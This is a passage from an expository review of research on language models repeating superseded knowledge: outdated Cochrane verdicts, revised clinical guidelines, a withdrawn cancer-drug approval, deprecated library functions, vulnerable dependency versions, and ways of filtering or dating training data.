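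Vladika and colleagues built a test from the abstracts of all Cochrane reviews in PubMed from 2000 to January 2024. They used GPT-4o mini to turn each abstract into a question and a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information. The resulting dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions. Most come from reviews that Cochrane never updated, but 1,535 research questions had at least two versions of a review, and the verdict changed for 512 of those, or a third. These 512 form a second dataset, MedChangeQA, which pairs each question's newest verdict with the one it replaced. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked all 512. They also checked a sample of 100 from MedRevQA and found 92 percent of the verdicts correct.

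| Verdict in MedChangeQA | Replaced version | Newest version |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 152 | 221 |
| Refuted | 123 | 131 |
| Not enough information | 237 | 160 |

The most common change was from too little evidence to a firm answer. Vladika and colleagues asked eight models the questions, without giving them dates or documents, and had them choose one of the three verdicts.

### Old verdicts and lucky guesses

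The eight models gave the old verdict for 32 to 41 percent of the 512 questions. A model that picked among the three verdicts at random would give the old one about a third of the time, and over 512 questions chance would put its rate anywhere from about 29 to 37 percent. Five of the eight models are in that range, so their rates alone are not evidence that they rely on outdated medicine. Mistral 24B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are above it, with DeepSeek-V3 the highest at 40.6 percent.

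Even those three may owe their scores to a tendency to favor certain answers regardless of the question. A model that always answered "not enough information" would give the old verdict for 237 of the 512 questions, or 46 percent, and one that always answered "supported" would do so for 30 percent. A model with no medical knowledge that chose between these two answers at random, giving the first 60 percent of the time, would reach 39.6 percent, slightly more than GPT-4o's 39.4.

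The prompts may have encouraged this habit. GPT-4o mini, which assigned the verdicts, had instructions to choose "supported" or "refuted" even where the reviewers' certainty was low. The eight models had no such instruction, and their prompts offered "not enough information" for cases with insufficient evidence. A cautious model could know the 2019 conclusion that antibiotics may have a small benefit and still choose the old verdict.

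Average recall, which Vladika and colleagues also report, removes the effect of habit. It takes the questions with each verdict, works out the share that the model got right, and averages the three shares. If a model gives the verdicts in proportions a, b and c whatever the question, its three shares are a, b and c, so

average recall = (a + b + c)/3 = 1/3

Anything reliably above 33.3 percent therefore reflects some knowledge of the questions.

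| Model | Gave the old verdict | Average recall, old verdicts | Average recall, newest verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.6% | 38.6% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 38.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral 24B | 38.7% | 37.6% | 35.5% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 37.3% | 39.8% | 34.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 37.1% | 37.2% | 35.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.4% | 37.1% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.2% | 36.6% | 39.3% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 32.0% | 35.3% | 35.7% |

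Six models did better on the old verdicts than on the newest ones, while Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 did better on the newest. Each recall figure could be off by about four points, and the models share much of their training text, so six out of eight is weaker evidence than it looks. The results suggest that the models lean slightly towards the old verdicts. The models also did poorly on both versions, and the best recall on the newest verdicts was only six points above guessing.

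Some wrong answers cite an outdated document. Mistral 24B answered that probiotics protect very premature babies from necrotising enterocolitis, a severe bowel disease, and cited a 2014 Cochrane review. In Cochrane's 2023 version, the verdict had changed from "supported" back to "not enough information". Vladika and colleagues read many of the wrong answers and report that outdated references were the most common explanation. Other wrong answers matched neither version. For example, Cochrane found too little evidence on routine malaria drugs for people with sickle cell disease in 2006 and recommended them in 2019, but Llama 3.3 answered that doctors advise against them.

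### Older reviews in the training corpus

Across the full MedRevQA dataset, the average score of five models was also lower for research from every year after 2016 than for research from any year before it. Vladika and colleagues say all the models have training cutoffs in 2023, which could explain a drop in the last two years but not one that begins in 2017.

Vladika and colleagues looked for the cause by searching the Dolma corpus for the exact title of each review. The mean and median number of matches fall almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. They suggest that older findings have had longer to spread through news, websites and later studies, and that models therefore store them more firmly. This fits the calculation in which a model that cannot tell two versions apart reproduces them in the same proportions as the corpus.

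A title count, however, is only a rough measure of how often a corpus repeats a review's conclusion. The 2006 and 2019 versions of *Long-term antibiotics for preventing recurrent urinary tract infection in children* have the same title, so a search for one also finds every mention of the other. The count misses pages that repeat the conclusion without the title.

OLMo 2 has the closest connection to Dolma, which Vladika and colleagues name as its training corpus, but it gave the fewest old verdicts of the eight models. This fits badly with the explanation that frequent old reviews produce old answers. Vladika and colleagues did not compare the number of matches for each question with OLMo 2's answer. That comparison would test the explanation, but it would need a way to tell versions apart when a review kept its title.

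### Successive versions of a guideline

Clinical guidelines allow a more exact test, because each version recommends something specific. Guan and colleagues searched PubMed Central, a free archive of full biomedical papers, and gathered 23,195 articles with the word "guideline" in their title or type. They used a language model to help link guidelines by the same organisation on the same topic into 3,411 sequences. The model then looked for recommendations that had changed between versions, and a second model checked that both versions covered the same patients and decision.

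The researchers had a model write an exam-style question about a patient for each of the remaining 721 changes. The answer choices in the resulting test, TempoMed-Bench, are the current recommendation, the older one, two plausible alternatives and "I do not know". Each question gives the guideline's name and year, such as the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity's 2024 guideline. TempoMed-Bench therefore tests whether a model can recall a particular version, unlike MedChangeQA, which tests which version it gives when the question has no date.

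| Model | Current | Older | Either alternative | "I do not know" | Older version's share of wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% | 64% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.2% | 22.7% | 18.8% | 0.4% | 55% |

The remaining answers were in an unusable form. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation in 71 percent of cases and the older one in 15 percent. When it chose a wrong recommendation, it chose the older one 84 percent of the time, compared with the one in three expected from random errors. The smaller models' mistakes were more evenly spread across the wrong options. The stronger models' typical error is thus to choose superseded advice, though the 84 percent figure may overstate this tendency. A language model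 made up the other two wrong options, which may have been easier to rule out than a recommendation that a professional body had once endorsed.

Models were less accurate when the current guideline was more recent. The decline was roughly linear, with no sharp drop at any model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidance is rarer in training text, which agrees with the title counts in Dolma.

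The absence of a sharp drop also means that some of GPT-5's 71 percent may not reflect recall of guidelines. A model cannot have trained on a guideline that appeared after its cutoff, so it must answer such questions correctly some other way. It may know the trials behind the new advice, which often come out years earlier, reason from general medical knowledge, or pick up clues from the answer options. In a published example about safety checklists in radiotherapy, the current recommendation is the longest and most detailed of the four options.

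### Questions about guidance no longer in force

Doctors and researchers also need superseded guidelines, if only to read old records. Until the end of 2024, a 3.5-centimetre lung tumour that had spread to several groups of lymph nodes in the middle of the chest, on the same side as the tumour, was stage IIIA. Under the staging rules in force since January 1, 2025, the same cancer is stage IIIB, but a 2023 record that says IIIA is not mistaken. The example comes from *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models with contrasts between old and new guidance.

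Exam questions go out of date in the same way. Huang and colleagues found that the lung cancer answer key in MedGUIDE, an older benchmark, largely follows guidance that has since changed, so a model loses marks for following the current guidance.

To test knowledge of old guidance, Guan and colleagues kept the patient and the options in each TempoMed-Bench question and changed only the year. One question describes a Korean woman with a body mass index of 24.2, a large waist, high blood sugar and a fatty liver. She has clinical obesity under the 2024 guideline, because her waist measurement confirms excess fat, but she isn't obese under the 2022 guideline, which set the threshold at a body mass index of 25.

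Each model's accuracy on the older guidelines was between 25 and 54 percent of its accuracy on the current ones. Guan and colleagues suspect that training makes models forget historical guidance.

The models can use the year in a question, but their scores on the old guidelines show that they do so far too seldom. A model that ignored the year completely would give the same answer to both forms of a question, and its score on the old guidelines would equal the share of old answers it gave to the current questions. In a run without search tools, GPT-5 got 79.7 percent of the current questions right, so it can have given the old answer to at most 20.3 percent. Because it scored 37.7 percent on the old guidelines, the year must have changed its answer in at least 17 percent of cases. For GPT-4.1, which scored 78.1 and 27.4 percent, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 5 percent.

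The models are not more accurate on questions about the older year than on questions about the newer one, which is evidence against the view that older guidance dominates what they store. But accuracy also falls for recently revised guidelines, as we would expect if older guidance did dominate.

A shift in the balance of text over time could explain both findings. A corpus from 2024 contains twelve years of papers that cite or repeat the new version of a guideline revised in 2012, perhaps more than ever repeated the old one, but almost nothing written after a 2023 revision. Models would therefore favour the old version for a few years after each change and the new one later. Clues in the answer options would widen the gap, because models tend to pick the option that looks best whatever the year. Guan and colleagues did not test either explanation. Counting how often each version of the 721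 recommendations appears in an open corpus would be a good start.

Guan and colleagues also tested models on guidelines with exactly two versions. For every year from 2000 to 2026, they asked whether the most recent guideline at that date supported the old recommendation, and separately whether it supported the new one. A model that has learned the revision history should switch its answers in the year of the revision. GPT-5 did this in 3.6 percent of cases and GPT-4.1 in 1.8 percent. The published percentages are all consistent with a total of 55 cases, in which case GPT-5 switched correctly in two and GPT-4.1 in one.

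GPT-5's answers followed no recognisable pattern in 78 percent of cases. When models endorsed only one version for all years, it was more often the new one. GPT-4.1 endorsed only the new recommendation in 22 percent of cases and only the old one in 5 percent. The standard is strict, since it covers 54 answers per case. Some questions also have no right answer, because the organisation may not yet have issued a guideline on the subject in the earliest years.

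### What search tools added

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 also took the test with two systems that can search the medical literature. ToolUniverse is a collection of biomedical tools that a model can call, and Biomni is a general research agent.

| Model | Search system | Correct on current guidance | Correct on older guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
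| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

The scores without tools are higher than in the main test, probably because the main test also includes two altered copies of each question, with the options reordered or relabelled. With search, GPT-5's score fell by 3 points on current guidance when it used Biomni, the only loss, and rose by 14 points on older guidance when it used ToolUniverse, the largest gain. Scores on older guidance improved in all four comparisons. The models recalled least about older guidance without search, and searching for a guideline by name and year can find the exact document. Even so, the best result was only about half right.

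Guan and colleagues attribute the small gains mainly to conflicts between retrieved documents. Their example is a question about the follow-up that a 2022 Spanish guideline recommends after treatment for a rare stomach and bowel tumour. The system retrieved the guideline along with other pages and answered wrongly. There may be a simpler cause. In the published log, the record retrieved for the guideline contains a title, an abstract and a list of authors, and the abstract does not mention a follow-up schedule, so the model may never have received the recommendation.

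Vladika and colleagues retested five models on MedChangeQA with the abstract of the first PubMed result added to the prompt. The models' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that balances missed answers against false ones, rose by 3 to 16 points but still reached only 35 to 42 out of 100. One abstract chosen by a search engine may be the old review or a single small trial. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found that models can still fail when they are given the revised guidance.

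### A cancer drug that lost one of its approvals

Withdrawn drug approvals should be the easiest medical changes to track, because each has an exact date and an official notice. Sacituzumab govitecan, sold as Trodelvy, is an antibody that carries a chemotherapy drug to tumour cells. FDA (2021) granted it accelerated approval on April 13, 2021 for advanced urothelial cancer, the most common kind of bladder cancer, in patients who had already received platinum chemotherapy and an immunotherapy. Accelerated approval rests on early signs of benefit that a later trial may have to confirm. In this case, the evidence was a trial with no comparison group, in which tumours shrank in 27.7 percent of 112 patients.

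On May 30, the manufacturer, Gilead (2024), reported that the confirmatory trial had missed its main goal of showing longer survival than with chemotherapy. On October 18, Gilead (2024) announced that it would give up the approval for this cancer. The FDA completed the withdrawal on November 22, 2024.

According to Huang and colleagues, the 2024 guideline of the European Association of Urology (EAU) recommended that doctors consider the drug. The withdrawal of the drug's FDA approval superseded this advice within months. The summary of changes in EAU's *Muscle-invasive and Metastatic Bladder Cancer* (2025) records that the association removed its recommendations because of the manufacturer's decision to withdraw the approval.

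Trodelvy lost only its approval for bladder cancer, so "The FDA has approved Trodelvy" is still true, and 27.7 percent is still the correct response rate from the early trial. A model could describe the situation in 2021 with accurate numbers and still mislead a patient with bladder cancer. Huang and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a model argues persuasively from the response rate and the 2024 recommendation but leaves out the failed trial. They did not test whether any model does this.

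The FDA's handling of its own web page is better than most. It kept the 2021 announcement and put a dated update about the withdrawal above it, so anyone who collects the page now gets both in one document. The European Society for Medical Oncology's *FDA grants accelerated approval to sacituzumab govitecan for advanced urothelial cancer* (2021) reproduces the announcement almost word for word, and an update on the FDA's site does not change that copy. In a web crawl from before November 2024, both pages report the approval with no warning.

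### Few tests on withdrawn drugs

No published study appears to have tested directly whether language models can identify which drug approvals regulators have withdrawn. *Pretrained transformer models for predicting the withdrawal of drugs from the market* uses a drug's chemical structure to predict whether it will leave the market, and its models don't answer questions about the drug's current status.

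Researchers could test models with the FDA's *Withdrawn*, a list of 31 cancer uses of drugs that lost their accelerated approval, with the dates of approval and withdrawal for each. They could ask about each use as of a date before the withdrawal and a date after it. They would also need a matched set of uses that the FDA has kept, since a model that treated every accelerated approval as doubtful would otherwise score well without having learned which ones were withdrawn. Some entries need checking first. For example, the leukaemia drug Mylotarg was withdrawn in 2011 but has been back on the American market since 2017.

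Broader registers leave out cases like Trodelvy. *US postmarketed drug removals* notes that the United States lacks a comprehensive, current list of removed drugs and tries to supply one, but it excludes any drug that remains available for another use. *Drug and Clinical Candidate Drug Data in ChEMBL* explains that ChEMBL, a large open database of drugs and drug-like molecules, marks a drug as withdrawn only if it left the market for all uses and for safety reasons. Trodelvy meets neither condition, and Makena, withdrawn for lack of proven benefit, does not meet the second. A developer who used the ChEMBL mark to clean a training corpus would therefore miss both drugs.

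The closest evidence is about contraindications, the conditions in which a patient must not take a drug. In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) checked whether Wikipedia and a set of PubMed abstracts named three approved uses and three contraindications for each of 574 drugs. Together, the sources named 29 percent of the uses and 16 percent of the contraindications, while FDA labels covered both about equally. The researchers then tested five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on multiple-choice questions without access to documents. Accuracy on uses rose by 18.3 points from the smallest model to the largest, but accuracy on contraindications rose by only 5.0.

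The same imbalance probably affects withdrawn uses, since an approval brings trial reports, reviews and news, while its withdrawal often brings only a short notice. This is an inference, as Rayeed and colleagues did not study withdrawals. They cite a 2014 audit by Hwang, Bourgeois and Seeger that found more than a third of Wikipedia's drug articles had no update within a year of an FDA safety warning.

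When Rayeed and colleagues gave the models a passage stating the contraindication, the models used it as well as they used a passage stating a benefit. Consulting the official FDA label for such questions raised accuracy by 15.8 points when the label contained the fact. A withdrawn use is harder to look up this way because the label lists currently approved uses, so a model has to infer the withdrawal from the use's absence.

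## Deprecated functions in generated code

PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning, has had two functions for singular value decomposition, which factors a matrix into three simpler ones. The older is `torch.svd` and the newer is `torch.linalg.svd`. In 2021 the maintainers moved many such functions into the `torch.linalg` module and deprecated the old versions, which kept working. A language model that writes `torch.svd` in new code is repeating outdated guidance on how to use PyTorch.

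Calls to deprecated functions stay common in public code because nothing forces anyone to remove them. He and Xiao (2026), in *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries*, traced 830 deprecations in 33 libraries and found that the old call still worked after the notice in 68.6 percent of them. Most of these functions eventually disappear or stop working, but projects that stay on an earlier release of the library are unaffected. McDonnell and colleagues found that programmers replaced only 22 percent of deprecated calls, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*. Wang, Huang and colleagues searched public Python code for 145 deprecated functions and their replacements and found 9,022 pieces of code with an old function and 19,103 with a new one, so a model trained on such code gets about one old example for every two new ones.

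Software is convenient for studying superseded claims. A deprecation comes with a numbered release, so it has a date, and its notice usually names a replacement, unlike a retraction. Researchers can also run the code. He and Xiao, for example, ran each old call on successive releases to find the one in which it failed.

A deprecated call isn't always wrong, because a project may depend on a release that lacks the replacement. Functions other than the replacement can also be correct. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model completing the same program five times, at a point where the code had to check whether an object was near its goal. One completion used the deprecated `torch.norm`, one used its replacement, and three measured closeness with other functions.

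### How often models write the old call

Wang, Huang and colleagues cut each piece of code just before the line with the function and had seven models write that line. They then counted only the lines that used one of the two functions:

deprecated rate = lines with the old function / (lines with the old function + lines with the new one)

Among lines that used either a deprecated function or its replacement, the models used the deprecated one 25 to 38 percent of the time. Later papers, including *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025), misreport the highest figure as the share of all GPT-3.5's function calls that were deprecated. GPT-3.5 used either function of the pair in only 13.2 percent of its lines, so deprecated calls made up about 5 percent of all its lines, as the last column of the table shows.

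| Model | Deprecated rate after old-style code | After new-style code | All prompts | Old function as share of all lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 77.7% | 9.0% | 24.9% | 2.7% |
| CodeGen 2B | 89.6% | 11.3% | 32.6% | 6.1% |
| CodeGen 6B | 90.0% | 11.1% | 34.2% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 69.7% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 3.0% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 79.4% | 17.0% | 34.4% | 3.2% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 86.9% | 12.1% | 34.2% | 8.0% |
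| GPT-3.5 | 85.7% | 17.8% | 37.4% | 4.9% |

The code above the gap made far more difference than the choice of model. Where the original programmer had used the old function, the models wrote it in 70 to 90 percent of the counted lines, and where the programmer had used the new one, they wrote the old one in 9 to 18 percent. Programmers who call `torch.svd` also often use variable names and other functions from the same period, so the surrounding code acts like a date cue. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a model's best forecast changes once the context shows a document's age. Part of the effect may also be memorization, since the code came from public repositories and the models may have trained on some of it and reproduced the original line.

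The overall rate of deprecated calls depends on the mix of prompts, and this study had about twice as many new-style prompts as old-style ones. With equal numbers, GPT-3.5's rate would have been about 49 percent instead of 37. A programmer who asks for help with an old program should expect a much higher rate of deprecated calls than the average.

The rates also differed by library, from below about 20 percent for NumPy and scikit-learn to 50–70 percent for PyTorch. Wang, Huang and colleagues suggest that the models struggle when old and new calls appear in similar contexts, as they do when maintainers only move a function. Libraries with more similar contexts did tend to have higher rates, but there were only eight libraries, and seaborn had the least similar contexts and rates of up to 60 percent.

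These models are now several generations old. No published study appears to have repeated the count on the strongest models of 2026. Newer tests instead measure whether a model can write code for a stated version of a library.

### Writing code for a named version

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 Python problems written by hand, each about a change that broke older code in one of 26 libraries. Each prompt gives the task, the start of the code and the exact library version. The researchers run the model's solution with that version installed and check it with tests the model was not given. One problem is to draw a violin plot with version 0.13.0 of seaborn, a plotting library. GPT-4o mini set the smoothing with `bw`, a parameter that release had deprecated in favour of two others, and failed.

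The leading models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 48 to 51 percent of the problems. Most of the library versions dated from 2021 to 2023, within the period covered by most of the models' training data, so the main difficulty was choosing the right version of something the data probably contained. The failures also include ordinary programming mistakes, and the number caused by confusing versions is unknown because the study has no matching problems on functions that never changed.

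Running the code helped more than retrieving documentation. When the models received the error from a sample test and could try again, GPT-4.1 rose from 48.5 to 63.4 percent and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 44.2 to 70.4 percent. With retrieved documentation, GPT-4.1 reached 58.5 percent. The search found only about half of the relevant pages, so better retrieval might have raised that figure.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 29 releases of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. The models had to fill in missing calls, name functions from descriptions and recall their parameters. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed between releases than on unchanged ones. Accuracy on the changed functions fell towards the newest releases, and proximity to the training cutoff did not explain the fall. Guan and colleagues found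 the same pattern for medical guidelines.

Cipollone and colleagues call an error anachronistic when a function or parameter exists in some version of the library but not in the one requested. These errors were persistent, but the most common mistake was to use a function that exists in the requested version but is wrong for the task.

Adding a description of the needed function raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, while adding the version number brought no measurable gain. The second result is limited evidence that models ignore versions, because a modest gain on changed functions could disappear in the average. In the task with real code, unchanged functions outnumbered changed ones by about five to one, and the version does not affect the answer for an unchanged function.

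The models in this test also worked without tools or extended reasoning. Cipollone and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a coding agent looks up documentation only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge, and an old function that still runs gives it no reason to. That argument is strongest for functions deprecated without a runtime warning, but many old functions print one, which an agent could read.

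### When the prompt contains the new documentation

Current documentation in a prompt can contradict what a model learned in training. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 11 models with 270 changes from library releases after December 2023, later than the models' training cutoffs. For each change, a model had to write a short program using the updated function, given either a brief description of the change or that description plus the full documentation.

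With the description alone, 74.64 percent of the programs used the update in some way, and 42.55 percent of those ran. With the documentation, the figures rose to 92.87 and 66.36 percent. The second figure in each pair overstates how often a user would get working code, because it covers only the programs that used the update. The counts for GPT-4o mini, the best of the 11 models, show this.

| Kind of change | Number | Used the update and ran: description only | With documentation | With documentation, reasoning and a self-check |
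|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated or removed | 45 | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| Modified | 128 | 94 | 87 | 96 |
| Newly added | 97 | 34 | 68 | 79 |
| All | 270 | 153 | 195 | 215 |

Documentation helped most with deprecated and new functions. GPT-4o mini did slightly worse with documentation on modified functions, where often only one parameter had changed. Modified functions were the hardest kind across all the models.

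The failures give only limited support to the idea that stored knowledge overrides the prompt. With the best prompt, 195 of the 2,970 programs from the 11 models ignored the update. In 32 of these, about 1 percent of all programs, the model used only the old function. In another 82 it left the update out, sometimes by using an older related function, as when GPT-4o mini called `numpy.unique` instead of the new `numpy.unique_values`. Another 781 programs used the update but did not run, and almost half of those failed for reasons unrelated to it, such as syntax errors.

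Ashik and colleagues did not include unchanged functions for comparison, so some of what they attribute to conflict may only show that small models are weak at coding. Most of the 11 models tested had between 1 and 34 billion parameters, and the newest date from early 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably produce far more programs that run.

### Insecure library versions

Models sometimes have to specify a library's version, for instance in a file that lists the libraries a program needs. An old version may contain security flaws that researchers have since disclosed. As with retractions, the notice of a flaw is usually a separate document.

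In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and told them to write the version beside each library they used. In 36.7 to 55.7 percent of the tasks, at least one library version had a published vulnerability. The models also preferred old versions, with a median release date 9 to 31 months before each model's training cutoff. For requests, a library for fetching web pages, 75 percent of the versions given were 2.31.0. Older releases, like older Cochrane reviews, have had more time to accumulate mentions.

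Ignorance of recent discoveries explains little of this, because 72 to 91 percent of the vulnerabilities were public before the model's cutoff.

The headline figure needs correcting because whenever a model gave no version, the researchers assumed the newest release as of February 2026 and counted its flaws too. The insecure version counted most often (400 times across all ten models) was Django 6.0.1, which is newer than the training data of nearly all of them. When the models wrote a separate list of libraries instead, GPT-5.4 gave a version for only 6 percent, yet 28 percent of its tasks still counted as exposed. The study also drew its questions only from libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability. For GPT-5.4's 46 percent, 28 percent is therefore a better baseline than zero.

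The researchers then tried telling the models to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities, and separately giving them a list of the safest available versions.

| Model | Tasks with a vulnerable version | After the instruction | After the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 51.9% | 15.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.7% | 54.9% | 22.3% |

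The instruction made almost no difference, but the list removed most of the exposure. Some exposure remained because certain libraries had no release free of known flaws, and because the models added libraries that were not on the list. A small upgrade is rarely enough, since for 95 percent of the vulnerable versions, every release in the same major series had a known flaw.

Old versions also failed to install on newer systems. On a separate set of programming tasks, 91 percent of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs installed and passed an automatic check under Python 3.10, but only 34 percent did under Python 3.12, which no longer includes a component that many older libraries need.

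How often this matters depends on who chooses the library versions. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 code changes that AI agents proposed to software projects. Only 1.3 percent added a new library, and 75 percent of those specified a version. Agents working on an existing project mostly inherit its versions, so the exposure that Wang, Wu and colleagues measured applies mainly to new programs. Twist and Zhang did not check whether the versions were safe.

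### Replacing the call after generation

A developer can also leave the model as it is and correct its output. The method that Wang, Huang and colleagues call ReplaceAPI needs a list of deprecated functions with their replacements, and it works as follows:

1. The model completes the line.
2. A program checks the line for any function on the list.
3. If it finds one, it deletes the old function and everything after it, and inserts the new function's name.
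4. The model continues from there, writing the arguments and the rest of the line.

Suppose the model writes `U, S, V = torch.svd(A)`. The replacement program keeps `U, S, V =` and adds `torch.linalg.svd`, and the model then supplies `(A)`. The result uses the recommended function but is wrong, because `torch.svd` returns the matrix V and `torch.linalg.svd` returns its conjugate transpose. If `A` is square, the code runs without an error but computes the wrong result. The method cannot fix this because the variable names were written before the swap.

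In tests on six open models, 85 to 99.6 percent of the corrected lines used the new function, but this is easy to achieve because the program inserts the name itself. Only 31 to 48 percent matched the line that the original programmer had written. Some failures occurred because the model extended the inserted name instead of opening a bracket. For example, one model added `_meta_graph_def` to the inserted `tf.saved_model.load`, producing a different, invalid call. The tests used only new-style code, where the right line was known, so they left out the old-style contexts in which models write deprecated calls most often.

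Each correction requires a second run of the model, which takes extra time and tokens, and Liu and colleagues consider the delay undesirable in a tool that completes code as a programmer types. Someone must keep the list current, and the program must check which release the project uses, or it will insert functions that release lacks. The method also needs control over the model's output during generation. GPT-3.5 did not allow this, so the researchers inserted a comment asking for the new function and had the model write the line again. The new function appeared in 97 percent of the lines, but only 20.5 percent matched the original. Editing the model or making it unlearn deprecated functions would avoid the second run.

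## Dates and status labels in training data

Correcting a model's output line by line leaves the outdated information in its weights. A developer assembling a new corpus can address the problem before training by removing superseded text, replacing it with the current version, dating it, or labeling it as superseded.

The invented drug from the earlier calculation shows what each option could achieve at best. Its corpus has 800 documents from before the dose changed, all giving the old dose, and 200 from afterwards, half of which still repeat the old dose. Suppose the developer can find the 800 early documents but not the 100 later ones that repeat the old dose. A model that reproduces the proportions in its data would then behave as follows.

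| Treatment of the early documents | Probability of the old dose | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | Nothing |
| Remove them | 50% | The record of what doctors used to prescribe |
| Put the new dose in them | 10% | The same record, and old documents now give a dose nobody used then |
| Date them, and all later documents | 50% if the question has a late date, 90% if it has none | Nothing |
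| Label them as superseded | 50% | Nothing, if the model learns what the label means |

The late repetitions set the limit in every row. Replacement scores best only because it adds 800 documents with the new dose.

### Removing retracted papers

Retracted papers are the easiest superseded text to remove, because registers list them. A filter would work like this:

1. Download the Retraction Watch database and add the retractions that publishers have registered directly with Crossref.
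2. Match each record to the corpus by the paper's permanent identifier, or by title and year where the corpus has no identifier.
3. Use the stated reason for the retraction to decide whether to drop the paper, since some retracted results are sound.
4. Repeat the search for each new version of the corpus.

At the error rate Gracia measured in peS2o, about one in thirty removals based on title matching would delete the wrong paper. A filter also finds only papers that journals have already retracted, so the codeine report would have passed every filter for twenty years.

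Removing a retracted paper also removes the history of its claim. A model that had never trained on the codeine report could not explain why doctors once warned breastfeeding mothers so strongly about the drug, or recognise the claim when a user quotes it from an old review. The retraction notice alone doesn't fill this gap if it never repeats the claim. A developer who drops a paper should therefore keep at least one document that states what the paper claimed and why the journal withdrew it.

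A cruder filter would drop all text before a certain year. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that models predict text less well the further it lies in time from their training data, and that the decline is greater for text written after the training data than for text written before it. By this measure, a developer who must drop one end of the corpus would lose less by dropping the oldest text. But the measure covers text prediction in general, and an age filter also deletes facts that never changed.

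### Predicting retractions

A program could also try to find unsound papers before a journal acts. Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025), in *Pub-Guard-LLM*, collected 12,192 biomedical papers, some of which PubMed marks as retracted. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to classify a paper from its title, abstract, authors, institutions and journal, and to explain its verdict. Their measure was the F1 score:

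F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + sound papers flagged + retracted papers missed)

The model averaged 76.2 percent over five test sets, against 66.9 percent for the best alternative. At that level, it makes about 62 errors for every 100 papers it flags correctly. A program that flagged every paper would average about 47 percent because the test sets contain so many retracted papers.

Retracted papers are far rarer in a real corpus than in the general test set, where they made up 112 of the 500 papers and the model's F1 score was 68.6 percent. If false positives and false negatives were equally common, the model found about 77 of the 112 retracted papers and wrongly flagged 35 of the 388 sound ones, or 9 percent. At those rates, it would wrongly flag some 3.5 million sound papers in peS2o while catching about 8,400 retracted ones.

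The model also relies on reputation. Without information about the standing of authors, institutions and journals, its average fell to 66.5 percent. When the model had that information, a separate program found signs of bias linked to low-ranked journals in 1,011 of 2,192 test papers. Giving the model related sound papers cut total bias cases from 1,489 to 276, but its F1 score dropped to 49.9 percent, barely better than if it had flagged every paper. Chen and colleagues recommend using the predictions only as an aid to human reviewers. As an automatic filter, the model would remove a disproportionate share of work from obscure journals. It also would not help with guidelines that were sound when published.

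### Replacing old versions

Replacement requires pairs of documents, one old and one new. *When to Review* (2026), a study of continued training, obtained such pairs by aligning two versions of each Wikipedia page and keeping only the added sentences and the new version of the changed ones. The study had no matching revisions for program code, so its old and new code came from different projects. Consolidated laws and updated Cochrane reviews also come in pairs, but retracted papers usually don't.

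Developers more often add the new version and leave the old copies where they are. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, measured the result. Their method uses perplexity, which is e raised to the model's average loss per token, so that lower values mean the text is more familiar:

1. Take 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages and collect each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
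2. Compute the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version.
3. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5 percent of the values and average the rest.
4. Find the month with the lowest average. This is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

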